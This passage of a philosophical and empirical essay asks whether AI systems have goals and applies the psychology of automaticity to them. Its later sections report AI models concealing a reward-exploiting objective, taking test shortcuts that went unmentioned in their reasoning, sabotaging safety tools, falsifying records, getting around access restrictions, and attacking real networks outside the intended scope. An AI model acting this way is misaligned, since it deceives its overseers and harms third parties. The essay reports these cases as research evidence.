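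The experiment by Zedelius and colleagues suggests a limit to flexibility, because people who had barely seen a reward tried harder even when they could not earn it. Custers and colleagues explain this with two stages of processing. In the first, crude stage, even a faint sign of a reward increases effort. In the second, people who have become aware of the reward can also weigh it against other information and choose a strategy. If this account is right, the best evidence for unconscious influence on effort comes from people working for a reward they could not earn.

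The table gives the resulting profile. The third column assumes that the effects are real.

| Feature | What proponents claim | What the experiments show | What remains contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | People are unaware of the goal and of what triggered it | People rarely recognise the cue's influence | Whether they are also unaware of the goal |
| Unintentional | The goal becomes active without a decision | The start is unintended, but many of the actions are intentional | Whether a conscious desire comes between the cue and the actions |
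| Efficient | Gollwitzer and Bargh: yes. Custers and Aarts: pursuit takes effort | Pursuit can use capacity that another task needs | Whether activating the goal takes attention |
| Uncontrolled | Cues guide the goal in place of conscious control | Primed people often persist after a signal to stop | Whether they could stop, or drop the goal, if they tried |

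## From human goals without awareness to goals in AI systems

Some philosophers draw a conclusion about machines from the fact that people can act without awareness. In its simplest form, the argument has three steps:

1. People pursue some goals without being aware of them.
2. So a person can have a goal without being aware of it.
3. So a system that is never conscious could have goals.

Semler (2025) makes a similar argument in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. People often drive without being aware of every time they press the brake, and someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling that they want it. Semler concludes that an entity without consciousness could act intentionally, so lacking consciousness would not by itself prevent an AI system from being a moral agent.

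### From one goal to a whole system

Goal priming gives the first step only weak support, because many of the experiments have not replicated and participants may have been unaware of the cue's influence but aware of the goal. Everyday desires support that step better. *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (Mogensen, 2024) gives the example of wanting a holiday in the Seychelles. The wish comes to mind only when something triggers it, but it is natural to think that the person has had it all along. Still, they would recognise the wish as soon as anyone asked, so they are unaware of it only in the sense that they are thinking about something else.

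Srinivasan (2014), in *Are there really autonomous “unconscious” goals that drive behavior?*, describes control as a hierarchy, with conscious goals at the higher levels and lower levels nested within them. On this view, a driver who brakes without noticing is still carrying out the conscious goal of getting to work. The experiments with masked stop signals and masked coins are consistent with this view, since the unseen cues affected people who had consciously taken on a task.

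One genuine case is enough to establish the second step, so it follows from the first. The third does not follow, because it moves from a single goal to a whole system. A banknote in a drawer keeps its value while nobody is thinking about it, but it would be worthless if nobody had ever thought about money. Similarly, people might have goals they are not conscious of at the time, even if only conscious creatures can have goals.

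Semler recognises that consciousness might be necessary for having a capacity even if it isn't needed every time the capacity is exercised. A driver who brakes without noticing shows only that people can exercise their capacity for action without being conscious of doing so. Semler needs a further argument to show that something could have the capacity without ever being conscious.

The word "conscious" also changes meaning by the third step. Psychologists test awareness of a goal by asking people to report it, whereas the third step usually concerns felt experience. A person might feel drawn to a goal that they can't report. Semler's conclusion is only about felt experience, and Semler accepts that a moral agent must have information available for reasoning and memory. A machine that fits Semler's account could reason about its goals but would feel nothing, so a person with a goal they can't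 report is a poor model for it.

### Whether goals depend on consciousness

Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a state counts as a desire only if it could become conscious or is suitably related to the person's conscious states. Mogensen considers this a minority view, but the human experiments do not refute it, because a primed goal might well become conscious. *When unconscious rewards boost cognitive task performance inefficiently*, which reported the experiment with unattainable rewards, points out that people may become aware of the motivation an unseen reward gives them, either by inferring it from their behaviour or by noticing a change in their mood.

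Primed goals may also motivate people because of earlier conscious experiences. In Custers and Aarts's theory, the positive signal depends on a person's history, such as whether they were happy when they made money. An AI system that had never felt happy would not have that kind of history.

But happiness may have mattered only because it accompanied learning, in which case another kind of reward might have the same effect. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a system receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earned a high reward. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that this makes the system sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, meaning how useful they are for achieving something. Supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct examples, does not produce this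 sensitivity. Reinforcement learning is therefore the closest counterpart to the human reward signal, but the resemblance does not show that a numerical reward can play the role happiness plays in people.

Research on emotion gives some support to the idea that it could. Mogensen describes studies by Berridge and Winkielman, who briefly showed people happy, neutral or angry faces that they could not consciously see. The faces did not change how people said they felt, but they affected how much of a soft drink thirsty participants poured and drank. An unfelt emotional reaction might have influenced how much they poured and drank. Critics reply that the participants may have felt a change too slight or brief to notice.

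Even the most convincing result of this kind would not settle the third step, because all the participants are conscious creatures. The case for goals without any consciousness therefore needs other support.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, imagine that an advanced alien species makes contact with us. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires without being sure whether they were conscious. This shows that we can recognise desires without first establishing consciousness, but not that desires can exist without it. Similarly, people could recognise water long before they knew that it contained hydrogen, even though water cannot exist without hydrogen.

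Corporations may be a real example. People say that a company wants to enter a new market, and Mogensen cites evidence that they mean this literally. But as Semler notes, a corporation contains conscious members. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that corporations have mental states at all. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on their debate with Butlin, they hold that something lacks mental states if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. On this view, a marionette lacks mental states because its puppeteer's beliefs and desires explain its behaviour, and a corporation lacks them because its employees' do.

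The strongest support for the third step comes from theories of what goals are. Semler points out that the most popular accounts of belief and desire define these states by what they do or represent, without mentioning feelings. If those accounts are right, a system that feels nothing could have goals, and the human cases mainly serve to answer people who think an active goal must be felt. Custers and Aarts are more cautious about humans, and consider it too early to call consciousness redundant in goal pursuit because researchers have not properly tested what it contributes.

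### What it takes to have a goal

Philosophers disagree sharply about whether language models have goals. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that systems such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense, starting from simple observations such as that they answer questions and make suggestions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words meaning. Much depends on what having a goal requires:

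| Account | What having a goal requires | Possible without felt experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Attributing the goal explains the system's behaviour better than a simpler description does | Yes |
| Representation | An internal state represents the goal and plays the right role in causing behaviour | Yes |
| Felt desire | The system is disposed to feel pleasure when the goal seems to have been achieved | No |

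The interpretation account owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, the strategy of treating something as if it had beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply it to language agents, which combine a language model with software that stores memories and plans. In one experiment, 25 such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Without attributing this goal to the agent, it would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common.

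The account needs some restriction, because we could also interpret a thermometer as wanting to display the right temperature. Dennett answers that attributing a goal has to explain more than a physical or engineering description does, and a thermometer's mechanism already explains everything it does.

Even when it is useful to attribute goals to an AI system, philosophers disagree about what that usefulness proves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is good evidence that it is one.

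The strength of the evidence that a system has a goal should depend on what attributing the goal predicts. If the party planner's usual venue were closed, an observer who attributed the goal would expect the agent to look for another, while one who thought it was following a fixed script would not. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) requires this kind of flexibility, counting a system as an agent to the extent that describing it in terms of goals is useful and that it adapts its behaviour in many environments to achieve coherent goals.

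Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find it natural to attribute goals to coding agents, which can divide a large task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. But language models have trouble with coherence, and a slight change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals, such as winning at chess or writing a poem, or whether one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, observes that purely behavioural approaches build in a requirement of coherence, which someone who treats representations as real internal states need not accept.

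Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the objections that users set an agent's goals and that current agents start each session without lasting memories. Neither objection seems decisive. People in a Stroop experiment name ink colours only because the experimenter asked them to, but naming the colours is still their goal. Similarly, someone with severe amnesia can still want a glass of water.

Working out which goal a model has is harder. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually assume animals have drives such as feeding and fleeing. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and different combinations of them can explain the same behaviour. For example, a chatbot that gives a wrong answer might represent the truth and aim to mislead, or it might aim to help and be mistaken.

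On the representation account, whether a system has a goal depends on its internal states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the Smallville agents satisfy this account easily, because their goals are English sentences in a text file that help cause their behavior. According to the lecture slides, Butlin grants that such agents represent goals but denies that this is enough for desire. His argument uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off, although he sees nothing good about having it on. Butlin thinks genuine desires must also play a part in practical reasoning, and that people must acquire and revise them in ways that tend to make them fit together. The Smallville agents fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals.

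Radioman seems to lack something that people normally have when they want things. But if he represents the radio being on and this representation guides his hand, he has a goal in the modest sense that most psychologists use. Butlin's conditions matter more for deciding whether it would be good for an AI system to get what it wants than for deciding whether a goal guides its behaviour.

Researchers can inspect every internal state of a language model, which they can't do with a person. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore expect the representation account to become easier to apply than the interpretation account. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that methods for matching internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile unless researchers also ground them in behaviour. An internal pattern that stands for "party" might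 occur in a system that is planning a party or just reading about one, and researchers can tell which only from the pattern's effects.

On the felt-desire account, a system that is never conscious has no desires. This account has trouble with ordinary cases, because people do many things on purpose without expecting pleasure. Mogensen therefore distinguishes two senses of "want". When George H. W. Bush agreed to demands from his political opponents, he explained that he didn't want to but felt he had to. He wanted to agree in the sense that he was motivated to, but he felt no enthusiasm.

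Mogensen suggests that wanting something with enthusiasm involves positive emotion, and that emotions may occur without consciousness. If so, a machine could want things with enthusiasm without feeling anything. But according to many theories, emotions involve monitoring the state of one's own body, and language models typically don't have one.

The psychological definition of a goal as a representation of a desired state is closest to the representation account. An AI system could meet this definition without enthusiasm or felt experience if "desired" means only that the system tends to bring the state about. Meeting the definition is enough for us to ask which features of automaticity the system's processes have.

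### Whose intention and whose control

In people, only the person's own goals determine whether a process is unintentional. With an AI system, "unintended" can refer to the goals of the developer, the user or the system. These invented cases show how the three can differ:

| Behaviour | Did the developer intend it? | Did the user intend it? | Did the system's own goal cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
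| A coding agent plans to fix a bug, as asked, and does so | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A coding agent plans to delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and does so | No | No | Yes |
| A chatbot adds a safety warning because of its training, without representing this as a goal | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot picks up the user's spelling mistakes | No | No | No |

Only the last column corresponds to the human feature. Deleting the test is intentional in the psychological sense even though others neither expect nor want it, just as a pupil who copies homework does so on purpose. The safety warning is more like an experienced driver's gear change. It serves a purpose, but the system has no separate goal of producing it.

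An instruction in the user's message becomes an AI system's own goal only if the system represents the requested result and this representation guides its behaviour. Otherwise, the instruction is merely a cue, like a word in a priming puzzle.

Control is similarly ambiguous. People may call an AI system uncontrolled because its operators cannot stop it, or because it cannot stop itself. If a chatbot keeps using a word that it aims to avoid, the process is uncontrollable in the human sense, like a tune that someone can't get out of their head, even though the user can end it by closing the window. If an agent keeps working after an order to shut down because it aims to finish its task, its operators have lost control, but the agent may have excellent control over what it is doing. The participants who went on looking for words after the signal to stop may also have had control over what they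 were doing.

To test an AI system for the human feature, a researcher has to give it a goal of stopping and compare it with a system that has no such goal, as in tests with people. Telling the system to stop is not enough, because if it doesn't stop, the instruction may never have produced the goal.

### Reports in place of awareness

Calling a person's goal nonconscious distinguishes it from their conscious goals. In a system that is never conscious, every goal is nonconscious, so calling one of them nonconscious adds no information. The distinction could apply to an AI system that had conscious experiences, but researchers would first have to establish that it had them.

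Whether or not a system is conscious, it might accurately report one thing that drives its behaviour and fail to report another. Levy (2024) describes the possibility of a machine that is access conscious because its parts broadcast their results for many other parts to use, and distinguishes this from felt experience. Reportability requires even less than access consciousness, since a printer can report that it is out of ink.

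As with people, researchers have to specify whether an AI system's report is about an input or about that input's influence. A chatbot might correctly identify a sentence in its instructions but fail to mention that the sentence changed its answer. Most of the travellers questioned at the airport could likewise report the input but not its influence.

A correct report can also be a lucky guess or an inference. A model might report that flattery influenced its answer because its training data contained many descriptions of models that respond to flattery. To rule this out, researchers could ask another model to explain the same answer, as Morris and Kurdi did when they compared people's predictions about their own attitudes with outside observers' predictions. The first model's report would be evidence of special access only if it were more accurate than the other model's.

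An inaccurate report, on the other hand, does not prove that the system lacks the information. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that a model's statements differ from its beliefs because it is lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that when a chatbot only converses, there is no clear line between what it does and what it says. If it contradicts itself, its actions can't show which statement to believe. If an agent also edits files or books flights, researchers can compare its statements with those actions. Such a comparison can reveal a mismatch. For example, *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models did not adjust the quality of their work to obtain outcomes they had said they preferred.

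### Looking for a limited capacity

To apply the idea of efficiency to an AI system, researchers would have to find a limited capacity that its processes share, as attention is in people. Showing that a process is fast or uses little electricity would not be enough, because it could still leave no more of that capacity for other processes.

Most language models are transformers, which pass each word or word fragment through a series of layers before predicting the next. In the standard design, the number of layers is the same whether the next word is obvious or requires a difficult inference. A model can't stop to think about a hard word as a person can, but it can write out intermediate steps and use them as further input. Goldstein and Levinstein note that prompting models to reason step by step significantly improves their performance on complex tasks. A process that works equally well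 without written reasoning might therefore count as efficient.

Written reasoning is an imperfect stand-in for attention, however. It is like giving someone a pencil and paper, which lets them do more but doesn't show how much attention the task was using. A model may also write out steps it doesn't need. If its answers stay the same without the text, the process doesn't depend on the text, but it may not leave more capacity for other tasks.

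Researchers could instead adapt the dual-task method and have a model do two things in the same response. If it did worse on both, the tasks might be drawing on the same limited capacity. But the model might also have confused the two sets of instructions, or had trouble with the longer input. Repeating the test with an undemanding second task of the same length would help separate these explanations.

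In their six experiments on primed goals, Marien and colleagues could draw on independent evidence that people have a limited capacity for executive control. Researchers running the same test on a language model would first have to show that the two tasks depend on the same limited resource. For instance, a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but two short tasks fit easily within that limit and need not compete for space.

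## Experiments on the four features in AI systems

Researchers have tested reportability in AI systems far more than the other features, and they have hardly tested efficiency. Many of the experiments study something other than a goal, such as a habit or a single word planted in the model. A result about a model's habits may not hold for its goals, just as a person who cannot explain their accent may still know what they want.

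### Testing for a goal

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. If a model's separate skills should let it solve 80 out of 100 tasks that combine them, but it solves only 60, the 20 missing solutions lower its goal-directedness score. By this measure, most of the Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI models tested were not fully goal-directed.

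Such a shortfall may also occur because combining skills is itself a skill. Someone who can juggle and ride a bicycle may still be unable to do both at once. A perfect score would not show whether the model represents the goal either, since the measure covers only behaviour.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural and internal evidence. The agent's performance depended on the difficulty of the task, but held up when researchers changed the environment without changing the difficulty. The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute and pass on), to look for information about the goal before and after the agent's written reasoning. This is close to what the representation account of goals requires, but a probe alone isn't enough,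 because it can detect information that the agent never uses.

### Describing a trained disposition

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, without ever describing it, and found that the models could describe it themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used the same three tests on models from the Gemma and Qwen families. One model learned to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards, and another to write insecure code. The third learned a game in which it had to get the other player to say a secret word without saying the word or giving away the aim. The table shows how often the models described themselves accurately:

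| Trained disposition | After a minimal change to one layer | After a larger change to all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting the player to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting the player to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

Only the game involves much of a goal, because the model has to get the other player to say "ring" and must find a way to do it in each new conversation. Some questions asked the model to pick its target from ten words, and others asked for a definition or a film title, so 66 percent is far better than guessing.

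An accurate description doesn't prove that the model observed its own disposition. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that training a model to take risks may also have trained it to call itself risk-seeking. Bozoukov and colleagues found results that fit this explanation. They reproduced nearly all of the accurate descriptions by adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations. The pattern for risk was unrelated to the one for insecure code, and when they swapped the two, at most 22 percent of the descriptions were accurate. If models had a general ability to observe their dispositions, we might expect the two patterns to overlap more.

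Plunkett and colleagues made the test harder by training in preferences that no single word describes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary people. The choices of one, "Macbeth", were all between flats that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. A random number between −100 and 100 determined how much each attribute mattered to him, and the model saw his choices but not the numbers. The researchers then worked out from the model's own choices how much weight it gave each attribute, and asked it in separate conversations to state those weights.

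The weights the model stated correlated at 0.54 with the weights it used. Answers from the original GPT-4o, which had not learned these preferences, correlated at only 0.10, so general knowledge about flats can't explain the result. After the researchers trained the model on examples of correct self-reports, the correlation rose to 0.74 for imaginary people outside those examples. The training also improved the model's reports about preferences it already had. A correlation of 0.54 still leaves about 70 percent of the variation in the weights unexplained, and 0.74 leaves about 45 percent.

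These reports concern what drives a decision, which most of the travellers in the airport experiment could not identify. The experiment shows that a model can report influences on its choices. It does not show that a model can report its goals, because a weight on ceiling height does not represent a desired state, and the model was answering on behalf of a character.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Looking Inward* (2024), models learned to predict how they would respond to a prompt, and did so better than other models trained on the same data. This suggests special access, but it may be access only to the output and not to its causes. A model could work out its response and then report a property of it, much as someone can tell whether they would laugh at a joke by imagining hearing it. Song and colleagues argued that models are better at predicting any model similar to themselves,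 and found no extra advantage when a model predicted itself.

### Detecting a planted concept

Researchers can better judge whether a report of an internal state is correct if they create the state themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for requests about other words, which left a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey then added such patterns to the activations of several of Anthropic's Claude models while asking whether they detected an "injected thought".

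At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept and named it correctly on about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. The injected patterns also didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

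Some of the failures resemble people's unawareness of what influences them. With the pattern for "ocean", a model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had shaped the answer, but the model didn't report detecting it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose a simpler interpretation of the successes, that a model might detect only that something is unusual, without representing anything about its own states. Similarly, a smoke alarm responds reliably to smoke without representing that it has detected any. To test this interpretation, they added a condition in which they left the model's activations unchanged and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

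Singh and colleagues reproduced Lindsey's basic result in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, but both models also reported an injected thought when only the prompt was unusual. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably tell the two interventions apart. This undermines the claim that these models specifically detect changes to their activations. The researchers could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used, which might do better.

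Singh and colleagues also re-examined *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, 2025), which found that models could learn from examples to report some of their own activations. Each example paired a sentence with a label that depended on how the model's activations responded to it. But a simple classifier given only the input predicted the labels just as well. When Singh and colleagues chose labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common answer. The model had probably learned which kinds of sentences got which label.

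*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how openly available models detect injected concepts. It compares three versions of Gemma3-27B: the base model, trained only to predict text; the version further trained as an assistant; and a version of the assistant from which researchers removed the internal pattern for refusing requests.

| Version of the model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
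|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant without the refusal pattern | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model often claims to detect an injection, but no more often when there is one than when there isn't. The assistant is much more cautious and nearly always right when it says yes. Without the refusal pattern, it detects six times as many injections but also gives some false alarms. This is probably because assistants learn to deny having thoughts, so a denial may reflect a trained habit rather than a lack of information. Psychologists face the same problem with people who withhold what they know.

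None of these experiments involves a goal. A pattern that represents bread does not give the model a goal involving bread, and no one has shown that detecting such a pattern helps a model identify its goals.

### Whether the model meant to say it

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to intention. A model read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the answer had no similar effect.

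The model's report therefore depends partly on a state that preceded the word, not only on whether the word suits the conversation. But the report is wrong, because Lindsey inserted the word. The earlier state did not cause it, as with the actor whose tears come from hay fever. The model can detect something like an intention without detecting whether it caused the output.

### Objectives that a model hides

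Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit biases in the scores given by reward models and to conceal this objective. A reward model is a second system that scores a model's answers in a common training method. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of four human teams with auditing tools still discovered the objective.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, put 100 general questions to an open reconstruction of this model. Its answers disclosed 2 of the 52 biases it was supposed to exploit. They then attached an introspection adapter, a small network add-on they had trained on hundreds of other models to make each describe its implanted behaviour. With the adapter, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the biases but still never stated the underlying objective of getting high scores from the reward model.

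The evidence for a goal is stronger in this case than for the trained habits. One of the 16 admitted behaviours exploited a bias that the training had not covered, which we would expect if the model had learned to seek high scores and not just a list of tricks. But a single example is weak evidence, because a tendency can also spread to similar situations without a goal.

The model had learned to keep quiet, so its silence does not show that it lacked the information. The adapter's reports aren't fully reliable either. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that had learned to underperform on purpose, 33.0 percent of the responses mentioned such behaviour, but so did 15.8 percent of the responses from comparable models that had not learned it. An individual confession can therefore be false, even if models with the behaviour confess more often.

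Without an adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described their implanted behaviours less than 10 percent of the time. With an adapter, accuracy rose from 37.7 percent in the smallest model to 77.3 percent in a much larger one, probably because the larger model contained more information about its behaviour that the adapter could bring out.

Researchers also have to check that the behaviour exists. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from the AuditBench collection, each with a documented hidden behaviour. Only seven showed the behaviour both on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and much more often than an ordinary model did. If one of the other six denies having its documented behaviour, the denial may be nearly correct.

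### Shortcuts that disappear from written reasoning

A model's written reasoning seems to provide a report without anyone asking for it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that does nothing except pass the tests.

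Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

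If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so the penalty did little to discourage the model from taking shortcuts openly. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the rise in unmentioned ones. The run was small and not part of any released model.

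The behaviour and the report of it changed in opposite directions within one model. It is harder to tell whether the shortcuts served a goal. When a model writes that it will make the tests pass without fixing the program, and then does so, the text is some evidence that it represents this result. A shortcut the model doesn't mention could come from the same plan or from a habit that training strengthened, and the penalty removed the evidence that would distinguish them.

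Asking a model about its reasoning afterwards may not help much. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could not even judge how long its own written reasoning was.

### Goals that nobody specified

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour that the developers did not intend. If a coding model tries ten solutions and only the two that tamper with a test earn a reward, tampering will become more common, even though the developers wanted working code. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more or less common. A trait that spreads this way is unintended by the developers, but it need not be a goal.

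IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper of November 2025 in which an experimental model trained on real coding environments began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. Such varied behaviour is hard to explain as a habit of cheating on tests. It doesn't establish a single goal of maximising reward either, since helping a malicious actor has no obvious connection with passing tests. The model may have learned something broader, such as a tendency to act like an untrustworthy character.

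A situation can also seem to activate a goal without any further training. Anthropic describes cases of models acting on motivations of their own against the user's instructions, for instance to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. The models altered records, hid a change to code, or mislabelled a transcript. If a model falsified a record to protect another model, the falsification was intentional, like deleting a failing test. But the model might have adopted the aim unintentionally, because nobody told it to adopt that aim and it may not have had any prior goal of doing so.

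The nearest counterpart to goal priming comes from the 2026 study that combined behaviour with probes. Goal-like cues unrelated to the agent's task affected what it did, much as finding "compete" in a puzzle affects a participant. But a cue might give the agent a second goal, or it might merely confuse the agent about which goal it had been given. Researchers could distinguish these by removing the cue and testing whether the agent still pursued what it suggested, much as Bargh's group used a five-minute delay. The test must be stricter for a language model than for a person, because the model can reread the cue for as long as it remains in context.

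### What models do without written reasoning

No experiment described here uses the dual-task method to measure efficiency, but several show what models can do without writing out intermediate steps. In many of the tests by Bozoukov and colleagues, the model had to describe its disposition in a single word. In the replications of the injection experiment by Singh and colleagues, the first word fragment of the response already contained the model's answer on whether there was an injection.

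Written reasoning can even interfere with a model's self-reports. In another experiment, Lindsey planted a concept in the model while it read an unrelated sentence, then asked which word it was thinking about. The prompt included the instruction "Answer immediately", and informal checks suggested that the Opus models did substantially worse without it. These self-reports therefore don't seem to need written reasoning, though they may still take up much of the model's capacity.

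Google's silent shortcuts likewise indicate that a model can take some shortcuts without discussing them, but not that it could take them without any written reasoning. It might have written out its work at length and left out only the step that would have revealed the shortcut.

In one of Lindsey's experiments, models had to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". While the model wrote the sentence, its activations contained the pattern for the word, so it could do both at once. To make this a dual-task test, a researcher would need to replace the copying with something harder, such as arithmetic, and measure whether the pattern weakened or the model made more errors. Even then, the result would concern holding a word in mind, not pursuing a goal.

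### Trying not to think about aquariums

Lindsey designed that experiment to test control. In one version Lindsey told the model to think about aquariums while writing the sentence, and in the other not to. In all the models tested, the pattern for the word was stronger after "think" than after "don't think". Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to telling it to do so. Sentences that mentioned the word but contained no request, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", produced much weaker differences or none.

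After "don't think", the pattern was usually still stronger than for words that the prompt had not mentioned. The experiment does not show whether the instruction to stop had any effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pattern has a strength of 10 after "think", 4 after "don't think" and 0 for an unmentioned word. If merely mentioning aquariums also produces a strength of 4, the model can strengthen the thought on request but cannot suppress it. If a mention produces a strength of 7, the instruction removed some of the thought. The difference between "think" and "don't think" is 6 in both cases, so it shows that the model has control in at least one direction, probably the promoting one, but not that it has counteracting control.

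It is also unclear whether the model is controlling a thought or preparing to say a word. Li found that models could shift their own activations on request, but Singh and colleagues object that the ability to choose what to write would explain this. Lindsey acknowledges a similar problem, although the prompts told the models to write only the sentence. In the older Claude models, the pattern lasted until the final layer, where it could affect the next word. In Opus 4.1, it had faded by the final layer, which fits a silent thought better than preparation to say the word.

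Models can also control their written reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability, and that Gemini models generally have more of this ability than OpenAI's. A model that can change its written reasoning on request may be good at control but give less trustworthy reports of its reasoning.

These experiments involve a goal in a modest sense, if the instruction served as more than a cue. Sentences that merely mention the word have a weaker effect, which suggests that the instruction itself matters. But the goal lasts for only one sentence and ends without any intervention.

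### Obstacles and orders to stop

AI agents provide stronger evidence of goals when they respond flexibly to obstacles during a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it found another way to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool.

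Such cases can have serious effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had given it internet access and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

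The goal in these cases came from the task, and only the means were unauthorised. The developer did not intend the actions, but the model seems to have taken them on purpose. These cases don't establish that the model was unable to stop. A restriction blocks one route to a goal without requiring the model to abandon the goal, so an agent that goes around it resembles the participants who kept looking for words after the intercom signal.

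A separate group of four incidents comes closer to a test of control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Claude would have had a good reason to continue if it believed nothing was real, so Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked.

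The acknowledgement rules out the explanation that the model missed the evidence, but it does not show that the model had a goal of stopping that failed to take effect. Perhaps it never formed that goal, or gave more weight to finishing the exercise, as people do when they say they shouldn't do something and then do it anyway. In some of the incidents the models did try to stop the task, so the goal of stopping can become active in this kind of situation.

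A proper test would resemble the stop-signal task, with researchers sending the agent a message at a random moment telling it to drop its task. They would also have to give the agent a chance to resume, as in the staged power cut, to check whether it had only paused.

### Separate features in the same model

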